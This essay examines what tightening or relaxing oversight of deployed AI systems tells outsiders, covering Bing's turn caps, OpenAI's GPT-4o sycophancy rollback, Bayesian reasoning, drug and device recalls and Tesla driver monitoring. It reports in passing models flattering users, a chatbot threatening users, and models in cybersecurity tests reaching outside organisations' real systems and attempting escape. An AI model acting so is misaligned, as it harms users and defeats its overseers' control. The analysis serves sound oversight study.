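# What Tightening of Oversight After Deployment Reveals About an AI System

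## What it means to tighten oversight after release

Developers of AI systems keep changing their products after release. Often they give a system more freedom, for example by giving a coding assistant access to the internet or letting a driver-assistance feature work on more roads. Sometimes they instead tighten oversight by monitoring use more closely, withdrawing a function, or making the system ask a person before it acts. People usually worry less about a product as they gain experience with it, so added supervision is slightly surprising, and those who cannot see the developer's data may try to learn something from the change.

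Oversight is the monitoring, restrictions and confirmation steps by which people supervise a system in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) has a similar working definition, in which one or more people monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. In one of the paper's examples, radiologists or emergency doctors review head CT scans that a tool has flagged for bleeding. Above them, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time.

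Suppose the hospital discovers several missed bleeds and starts having a second doctor read every scan. This is a tightening, which is a change after release that adds oversight or narrows what the system or its users may do. If the hospital drops the second reader a year later, that is a relaxing, which is a change that removes oversight or widens what they may do. An oversight trajectory is the dated sequence of these changes for one system or for one developer's successive systems.

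A trajectory shows only how oversight changed, not how much there was. If one hospital had two doctors read every scan from the first day and its neighbour added the second reader later, only the neighbour would show tightening, even though the first hospital had supervised the tool more closely from the start. More oversight also does not guarantee less harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

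### Watching more, allowing less, asking first

Monitoring means watching more. The best-known example is Tesla's driver monitoring, in which cars began using a camera to check whether the driver was looking at the road. Monitoring alone doesn't restrict what the system can do, but it changes how soon somebody notices trouble and whether anybody acts on it.

Restriction means allowing the system to do less. For example, the maker of an image generator might stop it from producing pictures of living politicians. A restriction works even when nobody is watching, but it also limits the many users who meant no harm, which is why restrictions tend to draw the loudest complaints.

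Confirmation means that the system keeps its abilities but must ask a person before it takes a certain step. A shopping assistant may fill the basket by itself and then wait for the customer to approve the payment. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a strict version for some biometric identification systems, under which an organisation may not act on a match until at least two trained people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers wrote that step into the rules in advance, so it is not itself a tightening, but a company that added it to a system already in use would be tightening oversight. Confirmation takes time at every use, and it doesn't protect anyone if the person approves without checking.

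Developers often combine the forms. A filter that reads every reply and holds back the dangerous ones is both monitoring and restriction.

### A deployed system is more than its model

An AI system includes more than its model, the trained network that turns an input into an output. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes the chatbot that the company added to its search engine that February. When a user typed a message, the system combined it with the recent conversation, the top search results, and a standing set of instructions that Microsoft calls the metaprompt. It sent all of this to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, which wrote the reply. Separate classifiers, smaller models that sort text into categories, checked users' messages and the system's output for harmful content. When a classifier flagged something, the system could withhold the reply, steer the user to another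 subject, or send the user back to ordinary search. Users also had to sign in with a Microsoft account, which let the company act against people who broke its rules.

Microsoft could change any of these parts without changing GPT-4 itself. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into layers. Changes at the model layer alter the weights, the numbers set by training, for instance through further training or compression. Changes at the system layer affect the instructions, the classifiers, the search component, the tools the model can use, or the routing that determines which model handles a request. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and the version it offers to programmers, and cases where one model replaces another in the middle of a session.

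Most tightening happens at the system layer. A developer can add a filter or cut off a tool much faster than it can train a model. The model's public name doesn't have to change, so anyone who tracks a system only by that name will miss much of how its oversight changes over time.

### The list by O'Brien, Ee and Williams

What seems to be the first systematic list of measures for AI models already in use came from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They had found very little public work on what a developer should do once a released model turned out to be dangerous. They borrowed the procedure from incident response in cybersecurity and drew heavily, for the list itself, on an earlier appendix by Shevlane and colleagues. It has five types:

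1. User-based restrictions. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list.
2. Access frequency limits. The developer caps the number of prompts in a given time, the calls the model may make to other software, the number of users, or the number of applications built on the model.
3. Capability or feature restrictions. These include filters on outputs, a shorter context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once), a forced restart after a set number of prompts, and limits on how far the model may act by itself.
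4. Use case restrictions. The developer forbids high-stakes applications, offers only narrower versions of the model, or takes away tools such as web browsing.
5. Shutdown. The developer withdraws the model from the market, cuts its power, destroys it, or keeps it offline until an independent review approves its return.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the five types and places them on a spectrum. A developer can combine several at once. Companies have already gone to the far end of the spectrum and withdrawn a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had yet become part of other companies' products, and they worry that developers will hesitate longer to withdraw models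 that many businesses depend on.

Of the three forms of tightening, the list mostly covers restriction. The same work treats monitoring as a separate stage, which the developer uses to decide when to act. Confirmation is missing, and the closest item to it is limits on autonomy. This may be because in 2023 most people used language models to get answers and few let them carry out tasks. These measures also depend on the developer still controlling access to the model. The developer can enforce almost none of them once people have downloaded the model and run it on their own machines.

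### Tightening and repair

Training a model further to remove a dangerous capability fits poorly with the other capability restrictions, because it is a repair that changes how the system behaves, while tightening changes how people supervise it. Gaube and colleagues put both under "intervene", which for them includes retraining and redesign. An outsider has good reason to keep the two apart, because tightening leaves the original fault in place.

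O'Brien and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between containment and remediation. In their example, a user is working with a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer can contain the incident immediately by disabling the account. To remedy it, the developer has to change the model so it no longer gives anyone such help, then test whether the change works and whether it has caused new faults. That takes time, so one would expect tightening to come before repair, if repair comes at all.

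A rough test is whether the old problem would return if the developer removed the new measure. If it would, the developer has tightened oversight, whereas a problem that would stay away because the system itself now works differently has been repaired. Some changes are borderline, especially instructions to the model. An instruction to decline a certain subject is closer to tightening because it narrows what users may do, even though it works through the model's behaviour. An instruction that helps the model read its search results correctly is closer to repair.

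### Bing's turn limits, February to June 2023

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited number of testers on 7 February 2023. According to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, the preview began with no limit on conversations. Problems appeared within days. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that the chatbot might insult users' looks, threaten their reputations or compare them to Hitler.

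In a blog post on the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its designed tone. The company offered two explanations: a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes adopted the user's tone.

On 17 February 2023, Prakash reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* that the company was considering limits. Microsoft introduced them the same day, as Silicon Republic confirms. In a further post, *The new Bing & Edge*, the company announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question from the user and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the system cleared the earlier conversation. Microsoft added that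 the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages.

In the terms of the 2023 list, this was an access frequency limit combined with a forced restart. It stopped conversations well before the length at which the fault had appeared, but did not make the model better at long conversations. The trigger, the event or finding that leads to a change in oversight, was what users had run into during ten days of public testing.

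Microsoft began relaxing the cap four days later. Its 21 February post, *The new Bing and Edge*, announced an increase to 6 turns and said many users wanted longer chats back. The technology site Neowin covered most of the later increases, from *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) to *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023). Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) covers one between those two.

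| Date (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | no limit | no limit | launch | Windows Central |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | tightening | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | relaxing | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | relaxing | Neowin |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | relaxing | Neowin |
| 6 March | 6 | not reported | tightening, by accident | Neowin |
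| 7 March | 8 | 120 | relaxing | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | relaxing | Neowin |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | relaxing | Neowin |
| by 25 March | 20 | 200 | relaxing | Pureinfotech |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | relaxing | Neowin |

Microsoft was also making repairs while it raised the cap. In the week when the cap rose to 8, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, Microsoft introduced a tagging system that helped the model distinguish the user's words from search results and its own earlier replies. gHacks took the higher cap as a sign that the tags were working. In release notes from about the same time, Microsoft also reported changing behaviour that had made some replies seem defensive or adversarial. When the cap reached 10, Neowin reported that Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi credited "steady progress with quality of experience". However, the first rise came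 before Microsoft had announced any of these repairs, and Microsoft attributed that rise to user demand.

It is also hard to infer Microsoft's reasons from the limits alone. By 13 March users could again hold conversations of 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had first seen trouble, and by June the limit was 30. Microsoft may have fixed the fault or decided to tolerate an occasional strange reply, and the limits would look the same either way. Not every entry reflected a judgment about safety. The drop to 6 turns on 6 March was a software error, for which a Microsoft executive apologised the next day. gHacks suspected that overloaded servers were one reason the daily limit stayed at 100 when the session limit went up.

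### Three questions for an outsider

An outsider is anyone without the developer's internal data, such as a user, a journalist, a researcher or, to some extent, a regulator. After a tightening like the one on 17 February, an outsider may want to know three things.

The published evidence of how dangerous Bing was before the change consists of unpleasant conversations, which Microsoft put at "a handful of cases". The cap also shows that Microsoft took these conversations seriously enough to impose a limit that annoyed many of its testers.

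The danger the system poses now is its residual risk, the risk that remains once the new oversight is in force. A cap of 5 turns probably prevented most of the bad conversations while it lasted, since they had tended to occur in much longer sessions. It could do little about a fault that showed up in the second turn.

Tightening oversight after release gives some evidence of how careful the developer is. Microsoft capped the length of chats ten days after launch and published its reasons, which counts in its favour. But it had launched without any cap, and it wrote on 21 February that internal testing would not typically have turned up such long chats.

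## Why developers tighten, and what can be inferred from it

Microsoft published its reasons for capping Bing conversations. Developers often explain much less, so outsiders have to infer the cause from the change itself. Besides a newly found fault, which is the obvious explanation, at least five other causes can lead to the same restriction, and they tend to leave different evidence.

### Six causes and the traces they leave

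In late April 2025 OpenAI discovered a fault in an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, only after releasing it. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), most tests before launch had looked good, although some expert testers had found the model's behaviour "slightly off". The rollout finished on a Friday. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. When developers tighten oversight because of a new fault, the change usually comes suddenly, targets one behaviour and follows soon after complaints from users.

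Greater capability can justify a restriction even when nothing has gone wrong. InfoQ (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, its published policy for testing for and responding to severe risks from its models. In tests without the usual safeguards, the model found and exploited two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. OpenAI restricts advanced offensive tasks in the customer version. A restriction like this comes with a new model and covers a whole area of skill, in this case hacking. Looser rules can stay in place for older and weaker models.

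Exposure is how much people use a system, measured in miles, posts, conversations or agent actions. Wider exposure multiplies any harm the system does and reveals rare faults. Drug trials, for example, are often too small to reveal rare side effects. The Hospitalist, a medical news site, reported that most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including a case, while a million patients would produce about 100. People may also start using a product differently. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier. A tightening caused by wider exposure tends to follow a jump in users or a new kind of use, while the rate of incidents per use stays about the same.

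A developer that starts looking harder will find problems that were already there. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed an incident in its own testing, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April. When a developer tightens oversight because of better detection, the incidents are much older than their discovery, and an audit or a new monitor comes just before the new restrictions.

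Legal pressure is the easiest cause to identify, because anyone can read the statute. California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which people talk to repeatedly over many sessions. It requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. Feinstein and Floyd's *SB 243* reports that the governor signed it on 13 October 2025 and that it took effect on 1 January 2026. If several companies introduce three-hour reminders around that date, the law is enough to explain them. Lawsuits and bad publicity are harder to connect to a particular change. One OpenAI update on its mental health work describes new tests that simulate long conversations, then reports that a court has consolidated several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health. The litigation may have hastened the tests,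 but mentioning both in the same post doesn't show that it did.

Sometimes the developer planned the change long before making it. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with some of its goals for security, safeguards and alignment. In April 2026 it reported that it had achieved two of them, one of which was to write an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. If the company later keeps data for longer to catch misuse, an outsider will be able to point to earlier evidence that the change was likely. Without a dated plan, outsiders have only the developer's word that it always intended the change.

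Developers may also tighten oversight for several reasons at once. By 27 October 2025, two weeks after California's governor signed SB 243 and two months before the law took effect, OpenAI had added break reminders for long sessions. The company was also dealing with evidence that some users were in distress, so the timing alone doesn't show why it acted. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) gives several reasons for a company-wide security effort that Anthropic began in April 2026: a new model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, heavier internal use of autonomous agents, and infrastructure that was growing too fast for the existing defences. Incidents that Anthropic discovered in July then led to further monitoring and stricter isolation of tests. These measures applied to Anthropic's own operations and not to a product on sale, but the reasons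 for tightening oversight of a product can be just as mixed.

### Bayes' rule with numbers

Since outsiders can rarely be sure of the cause, they need a way to update a probability. Bayes' rule provides one, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a serious fault are the chance that the system has one divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 10% chance, for example, means odds of 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. The rule is:

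odds of a fault after the tightening = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a tightening is if the system has a serious fault than if it has none. Suppose a developer tightens with probability 0.6 when there is a serious fault and 0.2 when there is none. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so a tightening raises the odds of a serious fault from 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) to 3 to 9 (a 25% chance).

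Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault, and that developers tighten oversight of 60 of these and 180 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 240 tightened systems, 60 have a serious fault. Learning that a developer has tightened oversight of a system therefore raises the chance that it has a serious fault from 10% to 25%, though most tightened systems are still sound.

The details of the change can matter far more than the fact that it happened. The table applies the rule to three kinds of tightening, using illustrative probabilities and starting from 10% each time.

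| What the outsider sees | Probability with a fault | Probability without | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any tightening | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 25% |
| An unscheduled change aimed at one behaviour | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | about 63% |
| A change due by law anyway | 0.95 | 0.9 | about 1.06 | 10.5% |

Even when a system has a fault, its developer is fairly unlikely to make an unscheduled change to one behaviour, because there are many other ways to respond. Such a change is still strong evidence of a fault, because developers of sound systems hardly ever make one. A change required by law is almost certain whether or not the system has a fault, so it gives almost no information about that system. The legislature's decision to pass the law may be evidence about chatbots in general.

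The starting probability also matters. With a likelihood ratio of 3, a 1% chance rises to about 3%, while a 30% chance rises to about 56%. Two outsiders can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from a tightening is and still disagree about how worried to be, if only one of them trusted the developer beforehand.

An observer can also easily count the same evidence twice. A developer that discovers one fault may add a filter, a usage limit and a warning in the same week. Multiplying the odds by 3 for each of them would raise the chance from 10% to 75%, but if all three have the same trigger, the chance is closer to 25%. A tightening also adds less evidence when its trigger is already public. People who had read the hostile Bing conversations knew about the fault before Microsoft imposed its cap, so they learned more from the cap about the company's response than about the chatbot. Inference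 from a tightening is most useful when the developer has not disclosed the trigger.

### When the developer changes nothing

With the probabilities from the first example, developers leave oversight unchanged for 40 of the 100 faulty systems and 720 of the 900 sound ones. A system whose oversight has not been tightened therefore has a 40 in 760 chance of a serious fault, or about 5%. This is modest reassurance, since the chance was 10% to begin with.

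Even this depends on the developer looking for faults. If it collects no incident reports and reviews no conversations, it will tighten only for other reasons, such as legal deadlines, with probability 0.2 whether or not a fault exists. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a year without tightening leaves the chance of a fault at 10%. If an outsider thinks the developer is as likely to be looking as not, a year without tightening lowers the chance only to about 8%.

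A long period without changes to oversight is more informative if the developer has shown that it monitors the system, and less so if the developer has an incentive to hide or delay a tightening that the public might read as an admission of a problem.

### How often regulators add warnings to approved drugs

Changes comparable to a tightening are common in medicine, which has kept records of them for decades, though an outsider may find a tightening alarming simply because it seems unusual. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines from living sources, such as antibodies) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, safety communications from the agency, and new boxed warnings, which are the most prominent warnings on a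 US drug label.

Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the 222 products (32%) had at least one such event. The 123 events included 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. For nearly all the affected products, the regulator added information or warnings while patients continued to use them.

Some features known at approval were associated with higher rates of events. Psychiatric treatments had 3.8 times the rate of events, products with accelerated approval 2.2 times, and products approved close to the FDA's deadline 1.9 times. Biologics had about 1.9 times the rate of ordinary drugs. Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so a quick review was not by itself a bad sign. Reviewers may finish sooner when the evidence is clear. An outsider can use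 such features to choose a starting probability before any tightening occurs.

More recent figures are somewhat lower. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues followed 560 products approved from 2001 to 2019 and found that the FDA had taken postmarket safety-related actions for 130 of them, or 23.2%, over a median of 12.1 years. That rate happens to be very close to the 24% of systems that developers tighten in the first Bayesian example, where only a quarter of the tightened systems have a serious fault.

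The rate also depends heavily on what one counts. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) covers 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 63.5% received new warnings and precautions, 11.5% received new boxed warnings, and 3.8% left the market for safety reasons. One could therefore report a problem rate of 64% or 4% for the same drugs. A count of AI tightenings would have the same flaw if it counted a reworded notice and a withdrawn function equally.

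New warnings also did not distinguish the failures among those cancer drugs. Of the 33 that later converted to traditional approval, 26 had received a safety action after release, compared with 6 of the 11 that were no longer on the market. Chance could explain the difference, and drugs that stay on sale have more time to receive warnings. Still, a quarter of the drugs with safety actions later gained accelerated approval for further uses.

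For AI products, the nearest equivalent is medical device recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with FDA recall records and found recalls for 60 (6.3%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices among 903 (4.8%). The share was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. Much of that gap may come from other differences between the devices. When Ren and colleagues modelled a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with wide uncertainty around both.

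The device figures probably understate how often developers tighten AI systems. Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that weren't labelled as recalls, and an update is the easiest way to change an AI product. Many of the devices had also been on the market for only a short time. All of these studies measure how often a regulator or manufacturer acted, which depends not only on how many products have serious faults but also on how hard somebody was looking.

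### Those who look harder find more

Hospitals offer a clear example of this effect. Patients with severe brain injuries often develop blood clots. Some hospitals scan a patient only when a doctor suspects a clot, while others scan everyone on a schedule, in one study twice a week. Mohan, Guru and colleagues (2026), in *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, pooled six groups of patients and found that the clot rate among those on preventive drugs ranged from 5.5% to 20.7% depending on how intensively the hospitals screened. A hospital that started screening more intensively could therefore see its recorded clot rate nearly quadruple without any change in its patients' health.

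Most of the extra clots would otherwise have gone unnoticed. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites an earlier study of trauma patients scanned weekly, in which doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots the scans found.

AI developers are in the same position as the hospitals. Anthropic's count of known intrusions during tests rose from zero to three within two days of starting its review, although the models had caused some of them months earlier. The two affected organisations that the company reached had not noticed anything either. Another developer with the same incidents but no review would have reported no intrusions. Outsiders who ranked developers by the number of tightenings would therefore place the one that searched below the one that didn't. Counts of the posts that social media platforms remove have the same problem.

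Better detection can also make a tightening come sooner. A 2007 US law gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs after approval. Among drugs that had a safety action within five years of approval, Doernberg and colleagues found that the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years before the new powers to 1.8 years after. The share of drugs with such an early action fell from 20.7% to 14.4%, though that drop could be chance. Since early actions came sooner but did not become more common, quicker discovery seems a more likely explanation than more dangerous drugs. However, the law had no clear effect on the time to a first action across all drugs, so the study supports this explanation but does not prove it.

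A developer that tightens because its new monitor has flagged thousands of messages may be reacting mostly to false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of such messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag almost 10,000 other messages, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for rare diseases and warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably.

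To tell whether a rise in incidents reflects a more dangerous system or better detection, an outsider needs to know whether the developer changed how it looks for them. A rise is bad news about the system if the method stayed the same, but one that begins on the day of a new audit may only mean that the developer had been missing incidents before.

### Bad news is not the same as more danger

A tightening can reveal that a system was worse than people thought and also make it safer than they thought. Suppose outsiders believe that an AI system causes serious harm in 1 in a million uses, when the true figure is 3 in a million. The developer discovers this and adds a control that prevents 80% of the harm, which leaves a risk of 3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.6 in a million.

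An outsider who works this out should raise the estimate of the past risk from 1 to 3 per million and lower the estimate of the present risk from 1 to 0.6. Someone who notices only the bad news may abandon the product just as it becomes safer. But the control must stop more than two thirds of the harm to bring the risk below the 1 per million that outsiders had assumed. A control that stopped only half would leave 1.5 per million, so the system would still be more dangerous than its users had believed before the announcement.

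Total harm also depends on how much the system is used. At 10 million uses a day, a rate of 3 serious harms per million uses means 30 a day, and the new control reduces that to 6. If use then grows to 50 million a day, the total returns to 30, even though each use carries a fifth of the old risk. A customer deciding whether to use the product cares mainly about the risk per use, whereas a regulator or a hospital has to deal with the total.

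OpenAI's work on mental health conversations shows how hard it is to estimate these numbers for a real product. In the same October 2025 post, the company said it had reduced replies that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. It did this mainly through further training, which is repair, but also through measures closer to tightening, such as routing sensitive conversations to safer models. The estimated improvement varies with the method. For conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar conditions, OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in real traffic. On a set of deliberately difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by almost 90%. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

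These comparisons use different conversations and, in the clinicians' case, a different starting model, so their results need not agree. Still, the wide range makes the residual risk hard to estimate. From a rate of 3 harms per million, a 39% reduction leaves about 1.8 per million, while a 90% reduction leaves 0.3.

OpenAI also published the percentage fall in harmful replies in real traffic without the starting rate, so readers can't tell how many people are still affected. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder, a technology news site, calculated that this is about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million weekly users. If 1% of them had been receiving a harmful reply, the 65% cut that OpenAI reported for such conversations would have lowered the number from 12,000 a week to 4,200. If the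 figure had been 10%, the number would have fallen from 120,000 a week to 42,000.

### Choosing supervision over repair

A developer that adds supervision without changing the system may not know how to fix the fault, or may have found that the fix would damage something users value. Either would be worrying, because the problem would return if the control failed or somebody found a way around it. Anthropic acknowledged this limit after its incidents in July, writing that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place."

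Developers may also tighten oversight for the innocent reason that supervision is quicker to add than a repair. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI needed one night to change its instructions and about 24 hours to restore the earlier version. The instruction change was somewhere between tightening and repair, but it was a stopgap. When OpenAI published its account on 2 May, it was still working to understand what had gone wrong in training and had not yet added tests for flattery to its release process. Similarly, by the end of August Anthropic had built a classifier that could block escape attempts during tests and had resumed its internal cybersecurity tests, but it was still investigating why the models had behaved as they did.

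In the first days after a tightening, the absence of a repair is almost no evidence that the fault is deep, but it becomes stronger evidence as time passes. Suppose one fault in five is deep, and developers repair 90% of ordinary faults within six months but only 20% of deep ones. If the developer has tightened supervision but not repaired the fault after six months, the likelihood ratio in favour of a deep fault is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The odds that the fault is deep rise from 1:4 to 2:1, and the probability rises from 20% to about 67%.

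This inference works only if outsiders would learn of a repair. A developer may fix a fault quietly and sensibly keep the monitor as a backup. Outsiders cannot tell that fault from one nobody has managed to fix unless the developer publishes results from tests run with the monitor switched off.

### What a relaxing suggests

The same reasoning applies in reverse when a developer removes a restriction, since it may have evidence that the system is safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer has fixed the fault, and that it would relax its oversight with probability 0.6 if it had and 0.2 if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio in favour of a fix is 3, so seeing the developer relax its oversight raises the probability of a fix from 50% to 75%.

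Commercial pressure makes relaxed restrictions weaker evidence that a fault was fixed. Restrictions annoy customers and cost money, and The Decoder described OpenAI as balancing psychological safety against intense pressure to grow quickly and turn users into paying customers. If a developer under such pressure would relax restrictions with probability 0.8 after a fix and 0.7 without one, seeing them relaxed raises the probability of a fix from 50% to only 53%. Microsoft's first increase of the Bing cap, which it attributed to users who wanted longer chats, is closer to this case. Tightening usually goes against the developer's immediate commercial interest, so voluntary tightening is often better evidence of a fault than relaxing is of safety.

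A developer may also relax one check because it has a better one. For example, an AI agent might have to ask for approval before every purchase. Users get tired of the requests and approve half of the harmful purchases without reading them. If there would be 3 harmful purchases per million without any check, the approval step reduces that to 1.5. A monitor that stops 90% of harmful purchases by itself would reduce it to 0.3, so the developer could remove the approval step and still make the agent safer. Someone who saw only that the approval step was gone would think the developer was being careless.

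In the summer of 2026, Anthropic briefly paused its internal cybersecurity tests. It resumed them with the new classifier, stronger isolation for the high-risk ones, and an alert to a human whenever the classifier flagged an attempt. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Most of that training resumed with a similar monitor, but some high-risk parts stayed on hold until people could review them or an updated monitor was ready. Because Anthropic stated what had to be in place before each activity restarted, outsiders have more reason to believe that it based the decision to resume on safety than if it had ended the pauses without stating any conditions. They still have to take the company's word that the classifier works.

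More precise monitoring can reduce the need for blunt restrictions in consumer products too. OpenAI has developed safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise signs of self-harm or harm to others that only become clear over time. In its internal tests, replies in everyday chats stayed broadly the same with the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference between the two versions. If the summaries catch dangerous cases reliably, they could replace a cruder rule that restricts everyone, such as a limit on long conversations.

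Developers can relax their written commitments as well as the restrictions on their products. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, assessed Anthropic's 2026 revision of its safety framework in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On balance, GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow, but it worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Dropping a promise that a company was never going to keep does not make its systems more dangerous, but it does suggest that outsiders were too confident before. They should revise their estimate of the past risk, as they would after a tightening.

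## Driver assistance: added monitoring and what crashes showed afterwards

A carmaker that recalls vehicles in the United States has to file a public report on the defect, the remedy and the events behind the decision. Outsiders can therefore learn more about tightened oversight of a driver-assistance system than about most changes to a chatbot, and crash reports sometimes help them judge how well the tightening worked. Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 left an unusually detailed record. Tesla added driver monitoring, although it disagreed with the investigation that led to the recall.

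### How a car checks its driver

Engineers rank driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over when something goes wrong. Tesla's basic Level 2 system, Autopilot, combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

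The driver supervises the system, and the car has to check that the driver is doing so. The simpler method is steering-torque sensing, which measures the turning force on the wheel and treats the slight pull of a resting hand as a sign that somebody is holding it. Because this doesn't measure attention, a driver can pass the check while reading a phone. A cabin camera comes closer to measuring attention because it follows the driver's eyes and head. But Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning*, a page for owners, says the system may give no warning when the camera is dirty, damaged or obstructed. If the driver ignores the first reminders, the warnings escalate, and eventually the car switches the assistance off.

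Because these checks are mostly software, a carmaker can change them by sending the car a wireless update. The update still counts as a recall if it remedies a safety defect, even though nobody has to visit a garage. The carmaker can later alter the remedy just as easily.

### What the regulator found in 956 crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer prompted the investigation. In June 2022, NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis (EA22002), a more advanced stage that often comes before a recall.

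According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. It excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. The initial count was therefore more than twice the number of relevant crashes.

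The remaining 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road. In the other 111, the driver seems to have accidentally switched off Autosteer by moving the wheel, leaving cruise control to hold the car's speed with nobody steering.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) examines whether the drivers had been paying attention. For 109 of the frontal collisions, the agency had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. This was at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was at least ten. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on what drivers did before impact, the driver braked less than a second before the crash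 or not at all.

These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks without paying attention, so the defect lay partly in the oversight itself. A Level 2 system depends on a human to catch its errors, which makes its faults harder to separate from its supervision than those of a chatbot that insults people. A carmaker can therefore reasonably respond to inattentive drivers by tightening the checks on them.

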